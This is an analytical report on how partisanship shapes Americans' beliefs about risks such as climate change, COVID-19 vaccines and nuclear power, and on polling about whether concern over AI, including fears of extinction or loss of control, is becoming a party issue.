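More educated Republicans have firmer opinions about the cause of warming. Among Republicans who didn't go beyond high school, 26% are unsure, compared with 10% of those with a postgraduate degree. The share who blame human activity is the same in both groups, but the share who attribute warming to natural patterns is 29% in the less educated group and 48% in the more educated one.

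Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with Greater Science Literacy and Education Have More Polarized Beliefs on Controversial Science Topics*, used a large national survey to study beliefs about several scientific topics. Better-educated and more scientifically literate people were further apart on climate change, evolution, the Big Bang and stem cell research. There was little sign of political division over genetically modified food or nanotechnology. Knowledge seems to widen disagreements that politics or religion has already started, rather than create new ones.

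The other limit is that Hornsey and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25 between belief in climate change and scores on factual tests in the pooled international data. They note, however, that in American samples, Democrats and independents who rate their own knowledge highly are much more likely to believe in climate change than those who don't, while Republicans who do so are hardly more likely to believe in it than other Republicans. Kahan's result doesn't show that teaching people science is useless or harmful, because he compared different people at one time and didn't test the effect of teaching.

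### COVID-19 and vaccines

Democrats and Republicans disagreed about the danger of COVID-19 almost from the start. In a Pew poll in mid-March 2020, 59% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans called the virus a major threat to the health of the US population. By July the figures had risen to 85% and 46%, and the gap between the parties had grown from 26 points to 39.

Republicans' distrust of the experts came after their doubts about the danger. In March 2020, roughly 85% of people in each party trusted the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), according to the Washington Examiner's *RFK Jr. vaccine changes have hurt trust, with even some Republicans wary*. If distrust of the agency had made Republicans doubt the danger, one would expect the distrust to appear first. The order fits better with the case of Tom, who found a warning implausible and then thought less of the academy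 that gave it. It fits equally well with a simpler account in which Republicans disliked the closures and mask rules that health experts went on to recommend.

Democrats and Republicans also differed on COVID-19 vaccines after they arrived in 2021. In a January 2026 tracking poll of 1,426 adults by KFF, a health research organization, 79% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were confident that COVID-19 vaccines are safe for children (KFF, 2026). Confidence in the hepatitis B vaccine was 85% among Democrats and 61% among Republicans. At least eight in ten people in each party were confident in the polio vaccine and the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine.

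KFF's figures are compatible with two explanations. Doubts about the newer vaccine may have carried over to other vaccines, as distrust of the academy's famine warning carried over to solar storms. Republicans may instead have been responding to the Trump administration's recent decision to stop recommending some vaccines, including hepatitis B, for all children.

Republicans and Democrats disagree much more about whether to require the MMR vaccine than about whether its benefits outweigh its risks. In one national survey, 92% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans thought the benefits outweigh the risks (CIDRAP, *Surveys find strong confidence in childhood vaccines but deepening partisan divides*). In 2016, 79% of Republicans and 83% of Democrats thought that children should have to be vaccinated with MMR to attend public school. By 2025, Republican support had dropped to 52% and Democratic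 support had risen slightly to 86%, according to the news organization The 19th (2025).

### Confidence in scientists

Republicans' confidence in scientists in general also fell during the pandemic. In April 2020, 85% of Republicans and about nine in ten Democrats had at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists act in the public's best interests. By December 2021 the Republican figure had fallen to 63%. It has barely moved since, and in October 2025 it was 65%, against 90% for Democrats (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026, *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*, a Pew survey of 5,111 adults).

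The sociologist Gordon Gauchat found in *Politicization of Science in the Public Sphere* (2012) that conservatives trusted science more than liberals or moderates did in 1974, but less than either group by 2010. The share of all Americans with at least some confidence in the scientific community has stayed above 80% for 50 years, although the share with "a great deal" dropped sharply in 2022, according to *The surprising truth about trust in science*.

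People seem to disagree less about scientists' competence than about their motives and their role in politics. In a 2024 Pew survey, nearly 90% of Americans called scientists intelligent, but only 65% called them honest. In the same survey, 67% of Democrats wanted scientists to take an active part in policy debates, compared with 35% of Republicans (Axios, 2024, *Americans are divided over scientists' part in making policies*). So someone can accept that climate scientists know their subject and still discount what they say.

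General confidence in scientists is a poor guide to what people believe about a particular risk. While Republicans' confidence in scientists fell sharply, the share of them who blame human activity for warming stayed about the same, at 23% in 2019 and 24% in 2022. This is probably because most of the Republicans who lost confidence had never accepted what climate scientists say.

Trust in a public agency can also change quickly when a different party takes control of it. Between September 2023 and January 2026, the share of Democrats who trust the CDC for information about vaccines fell from 88% to 55%, with much of the drop coming after Donald Trump appointed Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, as health secretary. CIDRAP's *US poll finds shifting vaccine trust amid health agency overhauls* reports that by April 2025 Republicans' trust in the government's vaccine information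 had risen about 10 points from its 2023 level, although by January 2026 only 43% of them trusted the CDC for this information. These changes could be reasonable rather than tribal, because an agency with new leaders and new advice may have become more or less reliable, and people who can't check the advice will look at who is giving it.

### Nuclear power and modified food

On nuclear power, Democrats are the more cautious party. The size of the gap depends heavily on what pollsters ask:

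| Question | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favor using nuclear energy (Gallup, 2025) | 74% | 46% | 28 points |
| Favor more nuclear plants (Pew) | 69% | 52% | 17 points |
| Government should encourage nuclear power (Pew, 2026) | 54% | 38% | 16 points |
| Put more emphasis on nuclear power (Gallup, 2026) | 52% | 42% | 10 points |

The first row comes from Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* and the last from Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026). In the latter, the parties were closer on nuclear power than on any of the five other energy sources, and they were 59 points apart on wind power. Support for nuclear power has also risen in both parties since 2020, according to the Pew Research Center (2026).

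All four questions are about policy. A Democrat may oppose new reactors because she fears an accident, or because she thinks solar panels are cheaper. The right is plausibly less afraid of nuclear power, but that is an inference from views on policy.

Genetically modified food is the usual example of a technology that worries many people in both parties. In a 2016 Pew survey, 39% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats thought it was worse for people's health than other food. Scientific bodies have repeatedly judged the modified foods on the market to be as safe as other food, so many people disagree with experts on this question regardless of party.

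### The white male effect

Americans' views on nuclear power differ more by sex than by party. Gallup found that 67% of women and 38% of men would oppose a nuclear plant in their area, a difference of 29 points, while Democrats and Republicans differed by 19. Men view nuclear power more favorably than women do within both parties. They also did so in 18 of the 20 places where the Pew Research Center asked about it between 2019 and 2020.

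Flynn, Slovic and Mertz described a broader version of this pattern in *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (1994). They asked about 1,500 Americans to rate 25 hazards. White men gave consistently lower ratings than white women, non-white men and non-white women, whose ratings were all fairly similar. Researchers call this the white male effect. Biology is an unlikely explanation, since neither non-white men nor most white men shared the pattern. About 30% of white men gave extremely low ratings and pulled down the group's average. They tended to be richer, better educated, more conservative and more trusting of authorities than other people.

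Kahan and colleagues later argued that the effect comes mainly from white men with hierarchical and individualistic values, who have the most to lose if society decides that industry or private guns are dangerous. This argument fits the climate evidence fairly well. In the pooled data of Hornsey and colleagues, sex and race each had a correlation of only about 0.03 with belief in climate change, and they conclude that conservatism is the main predictor among the three traits in "conservative white male". *Psychology of Climate Change Beliefs*, a survey in New Zealand, also found a cluster of doubters who were disproportionately conservative white men. The argument fits nuclear power less well, because the difference between men and women remains large within each party.

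### Whether one side is more fearful

According to a popular theory, conservatives are more sensitive to threats than liberals. Much of the theory's fame comes from *Political Attitudes Vary with Physiological Traits* (Oxley, Smith and colleagues, 2008). The researchers showed frightening pictures to 46 people in Nebraska with strong political opinions, and startled them with sudden noises. Those who sweated and blinked more were more likely to support military spending and the death penalty.

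The experiment had a small sample of 46 people, and its result hasn't held up. In *Conservatives and Liberals Have Similar Physiological Responses to Threats*, Bakker, Schumacher and colleagues (2020) repeated it with 202 participants and ran variations of it in the United States and the Netherlands. They found no reliable link between politics and bodily reactions to threat.

Some of the fears people report are linked to right-wing views and others to left-wing views. Brandt and colleagues (2021) analyzed answers from 60,378 people in 56 countries and territories in *The Association Between Threat and Politics Depends on the Type of Threat, the Political Domain, and the Country*. People who worried about violence tended to have more right-wing views on cultural matters, while people who worried about losing their jobs or being unable to pay for things tended to have more left-wing views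 on the economy. Both patterns had exceptions, and the links varied by country.

Democrats worry more than Republicans about environmental problems, but environmental polls alone do not show that liberals are more fearful in general. At least half of Democrats worry a great deal about every environmental problem that Gallup listed in March 2026, while the share of Republicans who do ranges from 6% for climate change to 38% for polluted drinking water (UPI, 2026). If Republicans were simply less fearful, all their figures would be lower by a similar amount. Democrats and Republicans worry about whether energy will be available and affordable at similar rates, with 38% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans very worried in 2025.

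During the pandemic, Democrats were more worried than Republicans about the virus but less worried about the vaccine. This difference is hard to explain if one party is simply more fearful than the other.

### Beliefs about the end of the world

People bring beliefs about the end of the world to forecasts of catastrophe, as well as their party and ideology. For *End of world beliefs are common*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) ran six pilot studies and then surveyed 1,409 Americans, including Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. About 29% agreed that the world would end in their lifetime.

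A 25-item questionnaire measured how soon people expect the world to end, whether they think humans will cause it, whether they think God or another supernatural force will, how much control they feel they have over it, and whether they think it will be good or bad. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant one class of risk (economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological) and asked how severe the risk was, how much of it the participant would tolerate, and whether the participant would support three extreme actions against it: spending 10% of national income on the problem, imposing martial law and overthrowing the government (Felton, 2026, *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End*).

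People who thought the end of the world was near, or that humans would cause it, rated the risks as more severe. Those who expected a divine ending were less willing to support extreme action. Surprisingly, people who thought the end would be good were more willing to support such action, and the researchers say they can't explain why. Perhaps some respondents agree with dramatic statements of any kind.

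Political orientation accounts for less than 6% of the variation in apocalyptic beliefs, and these beliefs still predicted people's responses when the researchers controlled for conservatism, religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking (Petrova, 2026, *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*), so they are more than a proxy for politics. According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), they account for roughly 15% of the variation in how severe people think the risks are and 16% of the variation in how much risk they will tolerate. The 6% measures how well politics predicts apocalyptic belief, while the 15% measures how well apocalyptic belief predicts perceived severity, so the two figures don't support StudyFinds' suggestion that apocalyptic belief matters more than politics.

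The 15% is also partly circular, because a person who already thinks that humans will soon destroy the world can hardly call nuclear war a minor danger. Hornsey and colleagues left perceived risk out of their analysis of climate belief for a similar reason. Because "extreme action" means things like martial law, the survey can't show whether apocalyptic beliefs affect support for ordinary measures such as disease surveillance or arms control. The more useful result is that two people who are equally convinced that catastrophe is coming can want opposite responses, because one blames governments and companies and the other attributes it to God.

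### From correlation to cause

Most of these figures compare different people at one time, or different samples at different times, so they do not show whether people take their beliefs about risk from their party or choose a party that shares their beliefs.

Gallup found that between 2001 and 2026, belief in human-caused warming rose from 72% to 90% among Democrats and from 59% to 65% among independents, but fell from 52% to 28% among Republicans. People may have changed their minds in opposite directions, or they may have changed their party affiliation. The simple average of the three groups is 61% in both years. If the groups were the same size, Republicans who blame human activity could have produced these figures by trading places with skeptical Democrats and independents, without anyone changing their mind. Both presumably happened, and only surveys that re-interview the same people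 over time can measure how much each contributed.

People who trust scientists are more likely to believe in climate change, with a correlation of 0.37, but the reason for this link is uncertain. They may believe in it because scientists told them, or trust scientists because scientists agree with them. A third factor, such as a dislike of government regulation, could also lower both trust and belief.

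### Which risks became partisan

For both climate change and COVID-19, experts proposed expensive remedies that gave governments more power over businesses and individuals, which offended people who already disliked such power. Party leaders also took opposite sides in public on both issues.

The history of the ozone layer suggests that regulation alone isn't enough to divide the parties. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that chlorofluorocarbons, used in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying atmospheric ozone. Although the evidence was still uncertain and the remedy was to restrict an industry, by 1978 the United States had acted to ban the chemicals in aerosols. After firmer evidence appeared in 1985, governments agreed on a treaty to phase them out worldwide. Chemical companies and some officials disputed the science, but no mass movement of ozone skeptics joined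 them. Politicians of both parties supported action, and substitutes that would cost consumers little were on the way.

School vaccination rules show a similar pattern. Parents have had to comply with them for decades, yet in 2016 Republicans and Democrats differed by only four points in their support for the MMR requirement. The gap widened after the fight over COVID-19 vaccines, though nothing about measles had changed. Genetically modified food has frightened people for years, but neither party has made it a cause.

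Open conflict between party leaders therefore best distinguishes the divided cases from the others, but the leaders didn't necessarily cause the division. They may have adopted positions their voters already held, and they had more reason to fight over climate change than over ozone because climate change would cost so much more to address. Surveys of so few cases, all chosen after the outcome was known, can't separate the effect of the leaders from the effect of the cost.

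## Polls on whether AI risk is becoming a party issue

Opinion on climate change became partisan over about 25 years. Polls that repeated the same questions found a gap between the parties that widened over time and was largest among the people best equipped to follow the debate. If opinion on AI is on the same path, polls should find a partisan gap that grows over time and is largest among people who follow politics closely.

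Testing whether AI risk is becoming a party issue requires asking comparable samples the same question, in the same words, over several years. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out that such data on AI are rare. The changes can also be too small to detect. The party gap on climate in Gallup's polls grew by an average of 1.7 points a year. If two polls each include 500 supporters of each party, the gap has to change by about nine points before chance is an unlikely explanation, which would take about five years at that pace. Over a year or two, polls of that size can therefore detect only a gap that is growing much faster than the climate gap did, so a steady gap is weak evidence that AI risk is not becoming a party issue.

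### Concern about AI in general

Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. Republicans were at first more worried than Democrats. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats said they were more concerned than excited. By June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats said so, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025).

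The parties reached the same level of worry because they were moving in opposite directions, so this result doesn't show that AI is a nonpartisan issue. The gap shifted by 14 points in two years, about four times as fast as the climate gap has moved on average. If these trends continued at the same pace, Democrats would be the more worried party by about 15 points in 2027.

The parties' levels of concern about AI may not keep shifting, and politics may not have caused the shift so far. The national share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI barely changed between 2025 and June 2026, when it was 52%, but opinion within age groups has changed a lot. Between 2023 and 2026, the share rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) has the full series.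 Young adults lean Democratic, so the narrower gap between age groups may partly explain why the parties converged.

Other research from 2025 also found little difference between the parties. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Wisconsin survey from October 2025 that asked 2,519 adults how risky AI would be for society. About 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans chose one of the top two levels of risk. Age made more difference, with 57% of people aged 18 to 25 choosing those levels, compared with 44% of people 65 and older. The website Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI, although conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination. Together, all the personal traits it tested explained only 8% of the variation in concern.

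In March 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,397 adults found that 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were "very concerned" about AI. This 21-point gap is hard to reconcile with the Wisconsin result from five months earlier. One possible explanation is that AI became a partisan issue over the winter.

However, the gap in the same poll is smaller on other measures. Including people who were "somewhat concerned" brings the figures to 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found that 59% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Republicans seem to share most of the pessimism but feel it less strongly.

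That doesn't fully explain the Wisconsin result, because the Wisconsin researchers also asked about degree. But they asked how risky AI is, while Quinnipiac asked how concerned people are. The parties may have agreed about the danger and differed in how much they worried about it. Opinion may also have changed, and nobody can rule that out without asking the Wisconsin question again.

### Extinction

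The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are about the possibility that AI will end the human race. In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov (2023)). The national figure was 43% that November, 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June 2025, so it has fluctuated without a clear trend (YouGov (2023); YouGov (2025)).

Liberals and conservatives have nonetheless moved apart. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. This is the best evidence that worry about AI catastrophe has started to follow political lines, because the same pollster ran both polls, several years apart, and asked about extinction instead of AI in general.

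The pattern on AI differs from the one on climate, where the parties moved in opposite directions, because on AI only liberals have changed. If conservatives had come to see fear of AI as a belief of the other side, one might expect fewer of them to be worried than in 2023. But AI became far more capable in those years and warnings about it became more common, so conservatives might have become more worried without the influence of politics. Their unchanged level of worry is therefore consistent with politics having affected them or not.

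The question also doesn't distinguish people who are "concerned" about extinction because they think it likely from those who are concerned because it would be terrible, even if very unlikely. The rise among liberals may therefore mean that more of them now think AI will kill everyone, or that they worry about it more without thinking it any more likely.

In 2023 YouGov tested whether other features of its first poll had affected the result. The question about extinction had come after one that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have made people more worried. In a second poll of 1,000 citizens, YouGov removed that cue, listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction and let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity. The share who were worried about AI was again 46% (YouGov). AI came fifth, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic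 (53%) and climate change (52%).

A YouGov survey from February and March 2026 gives figures by party, but on a different question. It asked 2,177 citizens about the possibility that any technology will end the human race, and 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned (YouGov). One can't compare this nine-point gap with the 17-point gap between liberals and conservatives, because party differs from ideology and because people answer general and specific questions about extinction inconsistently. They seem to worry more about a danger when it is named. Anyone who worries that AI will end humanity should also worry that some technology will, but only 41% were concerned about any technology, two points fewer than were concerned about AI alone in June 2025. The second 2023 poll also found more concern about extinction from AI (46%) than from any cause (43%).

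Several pollsters asked about AI catastrophe in September 2026, each in their own words:

| Poll | What people agreed with | National result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | They are concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico | There is a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| CBS News | They worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | A majority |

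The first row comes from the September release of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the second from Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026), and the third from CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). The difference between Quinnipiac's 73% and YouGov's 43% in 2025 doesn't show that fear of extinction rose by 30 points. Something can "potentially threaten" survival without ending it, and an AI that harms people might harm only a few. These national totals also don't show whether the parties disagree. A figure of 63% could come from two parties at 63%, or from one at 80% and the other at 46%.

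The partisan gap can disappear when pollsters ask about control of AI. In a poll of 1,033 registered voters by the consultancy Narrative Strategies, 50% of Republicans and 44% of Democrats picked "humans losing control of powerful AI systems" from a list of concerns. The six-point difference could be chance, but it doesn't suggest that Democrats worry more about this. A September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, found that similar shares of both parties wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In the same poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Republicans appear to want AI under control about as much as Democrats do, but to be less convinced that the present pace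 is dangerous.

### Which harms divide the parties

AI could harm people in many ways, and the parties disagree about some of these much more than others. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of about 1,300 adults in two waves, asked what effect AI would have in 13 areas over the next ten years. These are the shares who expected a negative effect in some of them:

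| Area | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection | 58% | 37% | 21 points |
| Jobs | 66% | 50% | 16 points |
| The economy | 45% | 30% | 15 points |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 57% | 9 points |
| Privacy and data security | 74% | 65% | 9 points |
| Medical research | 17% | 13% | 4 points |

The parties differ most on the environment, where they were already far apart before AI became a concern. YouGov's early 2026 survey found the same for technology as a whole, with 75% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans concerned about its effect on the environment. More Republicans than Democrats were concerned about its effect on moral values (75% to 63%). AP-NORC also found that the parties differed over whether limiting AI's environmental harm should be a priority.

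Some of the party gap on AI may therefore have carried over from an existing gap on other issues. A Democrat who hears that data centers use a lot of electricity and water can form a low opinion of AI based on her existing views about pollution, without any signal from her party about AI and without worrying about catastrophe. A pollster who asked only about "concern" would count her with people who fear extinction.

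Polls on data centers show that opposition on an AI issue can grow without becoming more partisan. Between Annenberg's spring and summer survey waves, the share of people who would oppose new data centers in their area rose from 49% to 61%. Opposition rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans, so the gap between the parties went from 18 points to 15.

### Regulation

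Democrats are much more likely than Republicans to want more regulation of AI, but majorities in both parties want it. In the spring of 2026, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans told Annenberg that the government had done too little to regulate AI. In the summer the figures were 80% and 58%. The gap between the parties was 24 points in the spring and 22 in the summer.

Annenberg's comparison is better than most because it interviewed mostly the same people twice. Of the 1,330 people in the spring wave, 1,241 took part again in the summer, so changes in who answered can't have masked much change in opinion. But the waves were only four months apart. If the party gap on AI regulation had grown at the average pace of the climate gap, it would have widened by about half a point in that time, far too little to detect. The result therefore rules out little beyond a sudden split over regulation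 in the first half of 2026.

Quinnipiac found a larger party gap on regulation in March 2026, at 29 points, with 88% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans saying that the government isn't doing enough. Annenberg's respondents could choose "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount", while Quinnipiac's could only say whether the government was doing enough. Chance and wording could explain the difference between 24 and 29 points.

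Agreement that the government should do more can also break down when people have to give something up. Goddard reports that respondents in the Politico poll were split on whether it is acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries to reduce the risk, and that Donald Trump's voters in particular cared about keeping the lead. Similarly, Republicans in the AP-NORC poll were more likely than Democrats to call economic growth and competition with countries such as China highly important, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a socially conservative think tank, found overwhelming bipartisan opposition to overriding state AI laws in three 2025 surveys of voters. Republicans' support for regulation thus depends on whether the question is about states' powers, China or companies.

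A majority in both parties doesn't by itself make AI different from climate change, since most Republicans also support international efforts on climate.

### Trust in the government to regulate AI

Democrats have become more skeptical than Republicans that the government will regulate AI well. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence that it would. By February 2026, the figures were 61% for Republicans and 74% for Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Trump had replaced Joe Biden as president between the two polls, and people seem to have been judging whoever was in charge, as with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

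Most Democrats now want more regulation of AI but distrust the US government to provide it. In March 2025, only 36% of them trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 54% trusted the European Union to do so. Among Republicans, 54% trusted the United States and about a third trusted the EU. Majorities of both parties distrusted China. These figures will probably change if control of the White House changes again, even if views of AI stay the same.

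AI is not yet a party issue in the way that climate change is, because neither party has won voters' trust on the subject. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to deal with AI and 21% trusted the Republicans more, while 39% trusted neither. Fox News (2026) found 51% for the Democrats and 46% for the Republicans in April, but so few people gave any other answer that most of those with no real preference must have named their usual party.

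That could change quickly. In a conversation published by the magazine The Argument, the participants compared AI with abortion. Polls had found that voters didn't want the Supreme Court to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, but hadn't shown beforehand how badly overturning it would hurt Republicans in the 2022 elections. Polls about AI measure opinions that most people have never had to act on, and an accident might change how much those opinions matter to them.

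### Trust in AI companies

Republicans and Democrats have diverged more clearly in their opinions of the companies that build AI than in their opinions of its risks. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats told Pew that they had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In 2026 the figures were 53% and 65%. The national figure was 59% both times, even though the gap between the parties grew from one point to 12.

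The Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of the reputations of well-known companies, shows the same change for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Its reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (The Washington Times (2026)). The chipmaker Nvidia and the social media companies Meta, X and TikTok also have better reputations among Republicans. In the same poll, 35% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had improved in the past year, so The Washington Times exaggerates when it concludes that Democrats have "almost no favorable view" of AI companies.

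Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, has a partisan gap of only one point and ranks 15th, while OpenAI ranks 68th. Early in 2026 Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, after the company refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Its smaller gap suggests that people respond to a company's relations with the administration as well as to its work on AI. But 2026 was Anthropic's first year in the ranking, so there is no earlier figure to show whether its gap has changed.

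Even so, low trust in AI companies is common in both parties. In September 2026, 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of these companies. In March, Quinnipiac had asked whether the people and organizations leading AI development represented respondents' interests, and 54% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans said no. Most of that gap comes from the 56% of Republicans who didn't know enough to say. Among those with an opinion, about 93% of Democrats and 88% of Republicans felt unrepresented. The gap could narrow or widen a good deal as the undecided Republicans make up their minds.

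Republicans have more confidence in AI companies than Democrats do, but they seem less ready to believe company leaders who warn of disaster. Confidence that a company will behave responsibly is different from trust in its leader's predictions. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes an earlier round of research that tried to persuade people to worry about catastrophic risk by citing warnings from the AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Liberals may have been closer to agreeing already, and people who find a warning plausible think better of its source. Liberals may also have reasoned that a company has no motive to exaggerate the dangers of its own product, though critics of the industry would dispute this.

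The same research found that people supported six proposed policies, including an emergency "kill switch" and stronger export controls on AI chips, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Advocates of regulation may therefore not need to convince people that AI could cause extinction.

### Trust in AI scientists

The University of Wisconsin survey found no party divide on how risky AI is, but found one on trust in scientists. Eom and colleagues report that Democrats and Republicans differ over whether scientists keep the public's interests in mind, and that their 2022 survey showed a similar pattern.

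This difference probably began before the debate over AI. Republicans who lost confidence in scientists during the pandemic would probably distrust people who study AI too.

So far, distrust of scientists has not led Republicans to dismiss the risks of AI. One reason may be that people associate scientists with the technology as well as with warnings about it. Eom and colleagues measured how much authority people grant to science by asking whether it produces reliable knowledge, whether scientists should have a say in public decisions, and whether science benefits society. Of those who scored high, 37% expected AI to bring large benefits to society, compared with 18% of those who scored low. The groups differed much less on risk, which 48% of high scorers and 53% of low scorers rated as large.

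People who distrust climate scientists have a reason to doubt the danger those scientists describe. Distrust of AI scientists may have the same effect, but it may also make people fear what the scientists are building. If AI researchers came to be known mainly for their warnings, Republicans' distrust of them might begin to lower Republicans' own estimates of the risk.

### People who follow the subject closely

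The major polls don't test whether the gap between the parties is largest among people who pay the most attention to politics. Annenberg gives its results by party and by how often people use AI, but not by both together. Quinnipiac likewise gives separate figures for party and for how much people think they know about AI.

Differences in how much people say they know about AI explain little of the party gap in concern. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 50% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Among Democrats, 49% said they knew at least "a good amount", compared with 36% of Republicans. If concern depended only on this self-reported knowledge, about 38% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans would be very concerned. The actual figures were 49% and 28%, so knowledge accounts for about one point of the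 21-point gap.

In the Wisconsin survey, 48% of people with no more than a high school education saw AI as a large risk to society, as did 48% of college graduates. But an average like this can hide opposite trends, as it did when Kahan and colleagues studied climate change and science literacy. More educated people might be more worried among Democrats and less worried among Republicans, so that the differences cancel out. Pollsters already record both party and education, so the easiest way to improve the evidence would be to publish AI results for educated and less educated supporters of each party.

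### Other countries

American conservatives are unusually skeptical about climate change, so a similar divide over AI in other countries would suggest that American politics isn't the only cause. The British research organization NatCen (2025) found that views of AI are linked to politics in Britain too. It measured people's politics on two scales, left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. People with right-wing views were more positive about the benefits of AI across a range of applications.

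This is the same direction as in the United States in 2026, where Republicans are more favorable toward AI than Democrats. General differences in attitudes to business and technology may partly explain this in both countries. But NatCen asked about particular uses of AI, so its results don't show whether the British left and right disagree about catastrophe.

Pew's 2025 international survey found that 34% of people were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, while 42% felt both equally (Tech Brew, 2025). The share who were more concerned was higher among Americans, at 50%. These totals aren't broken down by political leaning, and Pew would have to repeat the question with that breakdown to show whether a political gap is opening outside the US.

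### Size and direction of the gaps

In the table, "D +12" means that a view is 12 points more common among Democrats than among Republicans, and "R +12" means the reverse. For YouGov's question, D stands for liberals and R for conservatives. For OpenAI, the figures are differences in its reputation score. A single poll can show the size of a gap but not whether it is growing or shrinking.

| Measure | Source | Earlier gap | Latest gap | Change |
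|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | Pew Research Center | R +13 (2023) | D +1 (2025) | Closed |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity | YouGov | R +3 (2023) | D +17 (2026) | Changed sides and widened |
| AI is a large risk to society | Eom and colleagues | None given | D +2 (2025) | Little division in 2022 either |
| Very concerned about AI | Quinnipiac University Poll | None | D +21 (2026) | Unknown |
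| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, in Labow | None | D +22 (2026) | Unknown |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | D +24 (spring 2026) | D +22 (summer 2026) | No clear change |
| Would oppose a local data center | Annenberg Public Policy Center | D +18 (spring 2026) | D +15 (summer 2026) | No clear change |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI | Pew Research Center | R +16 (2024) | D +13 (2026) | Changed sides |
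| Little or no confidence in AI companies | Pew Research Center | R +1 (2024) | D +12 (2026) | Opened |
| Reputation of OpenAI | Axios Harris, in The Washington Times | R +1 (2024) | R +12 (2026) | Widened |

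## Experiments on who is accepted as an expert

Polls show that Republicans and Democrats trust different people, but they can't show why someone accepts or rejects a particular source. Experiments can help explain why by changing only one thing about a source, such as the conclusion a scientist reached or the politician who endorsed it.

### Equal credentials, opposite conclusions

Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011), in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, tested whether people recognize an expert by his credentials or his conclusions. They showed about 1,500 American adults the photograph and résumé of a fictional scientist who had a doctorate from one elite university, taught at another and belonged to the National Academy of Sciences. Participants imagined that a friend was thinking of relying on the scientist's book, then read an excerpt.

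The researchers chose the excerpt at random. In one version of the climate book, the scientist wrote that human activity is warming the planet dangerously, while in the other he wrote that it was too early to conclude this. Similar pairs of excerpts dealt with burying nuclear waste and with laws that let people carry concealed handguns. Participants then said whether they agreed that the author was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert.

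The answers depended heavily on whether the scientist's position suited the participant's values. When he called climate change an established danger, people with hierarchical and individualistic values were over 70 percentage points less likely than people with egalitarian and communitarian values to accept him as an expert. When he called the evidence unsettled, the egalitarian and communitarian group was over 50 points less likely to accept him. Participants judged authors who wrote about nuclear waste and handguns in the same way.

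Kahan and colleagues use this to explain why people disagree about what most scientists think. Someone who counts only scientists who agree with her as experts will remember many experts on her side and few on the other. When she later estimates what experts believe, she relies on that memory and sincerely reports that most of them share her view.

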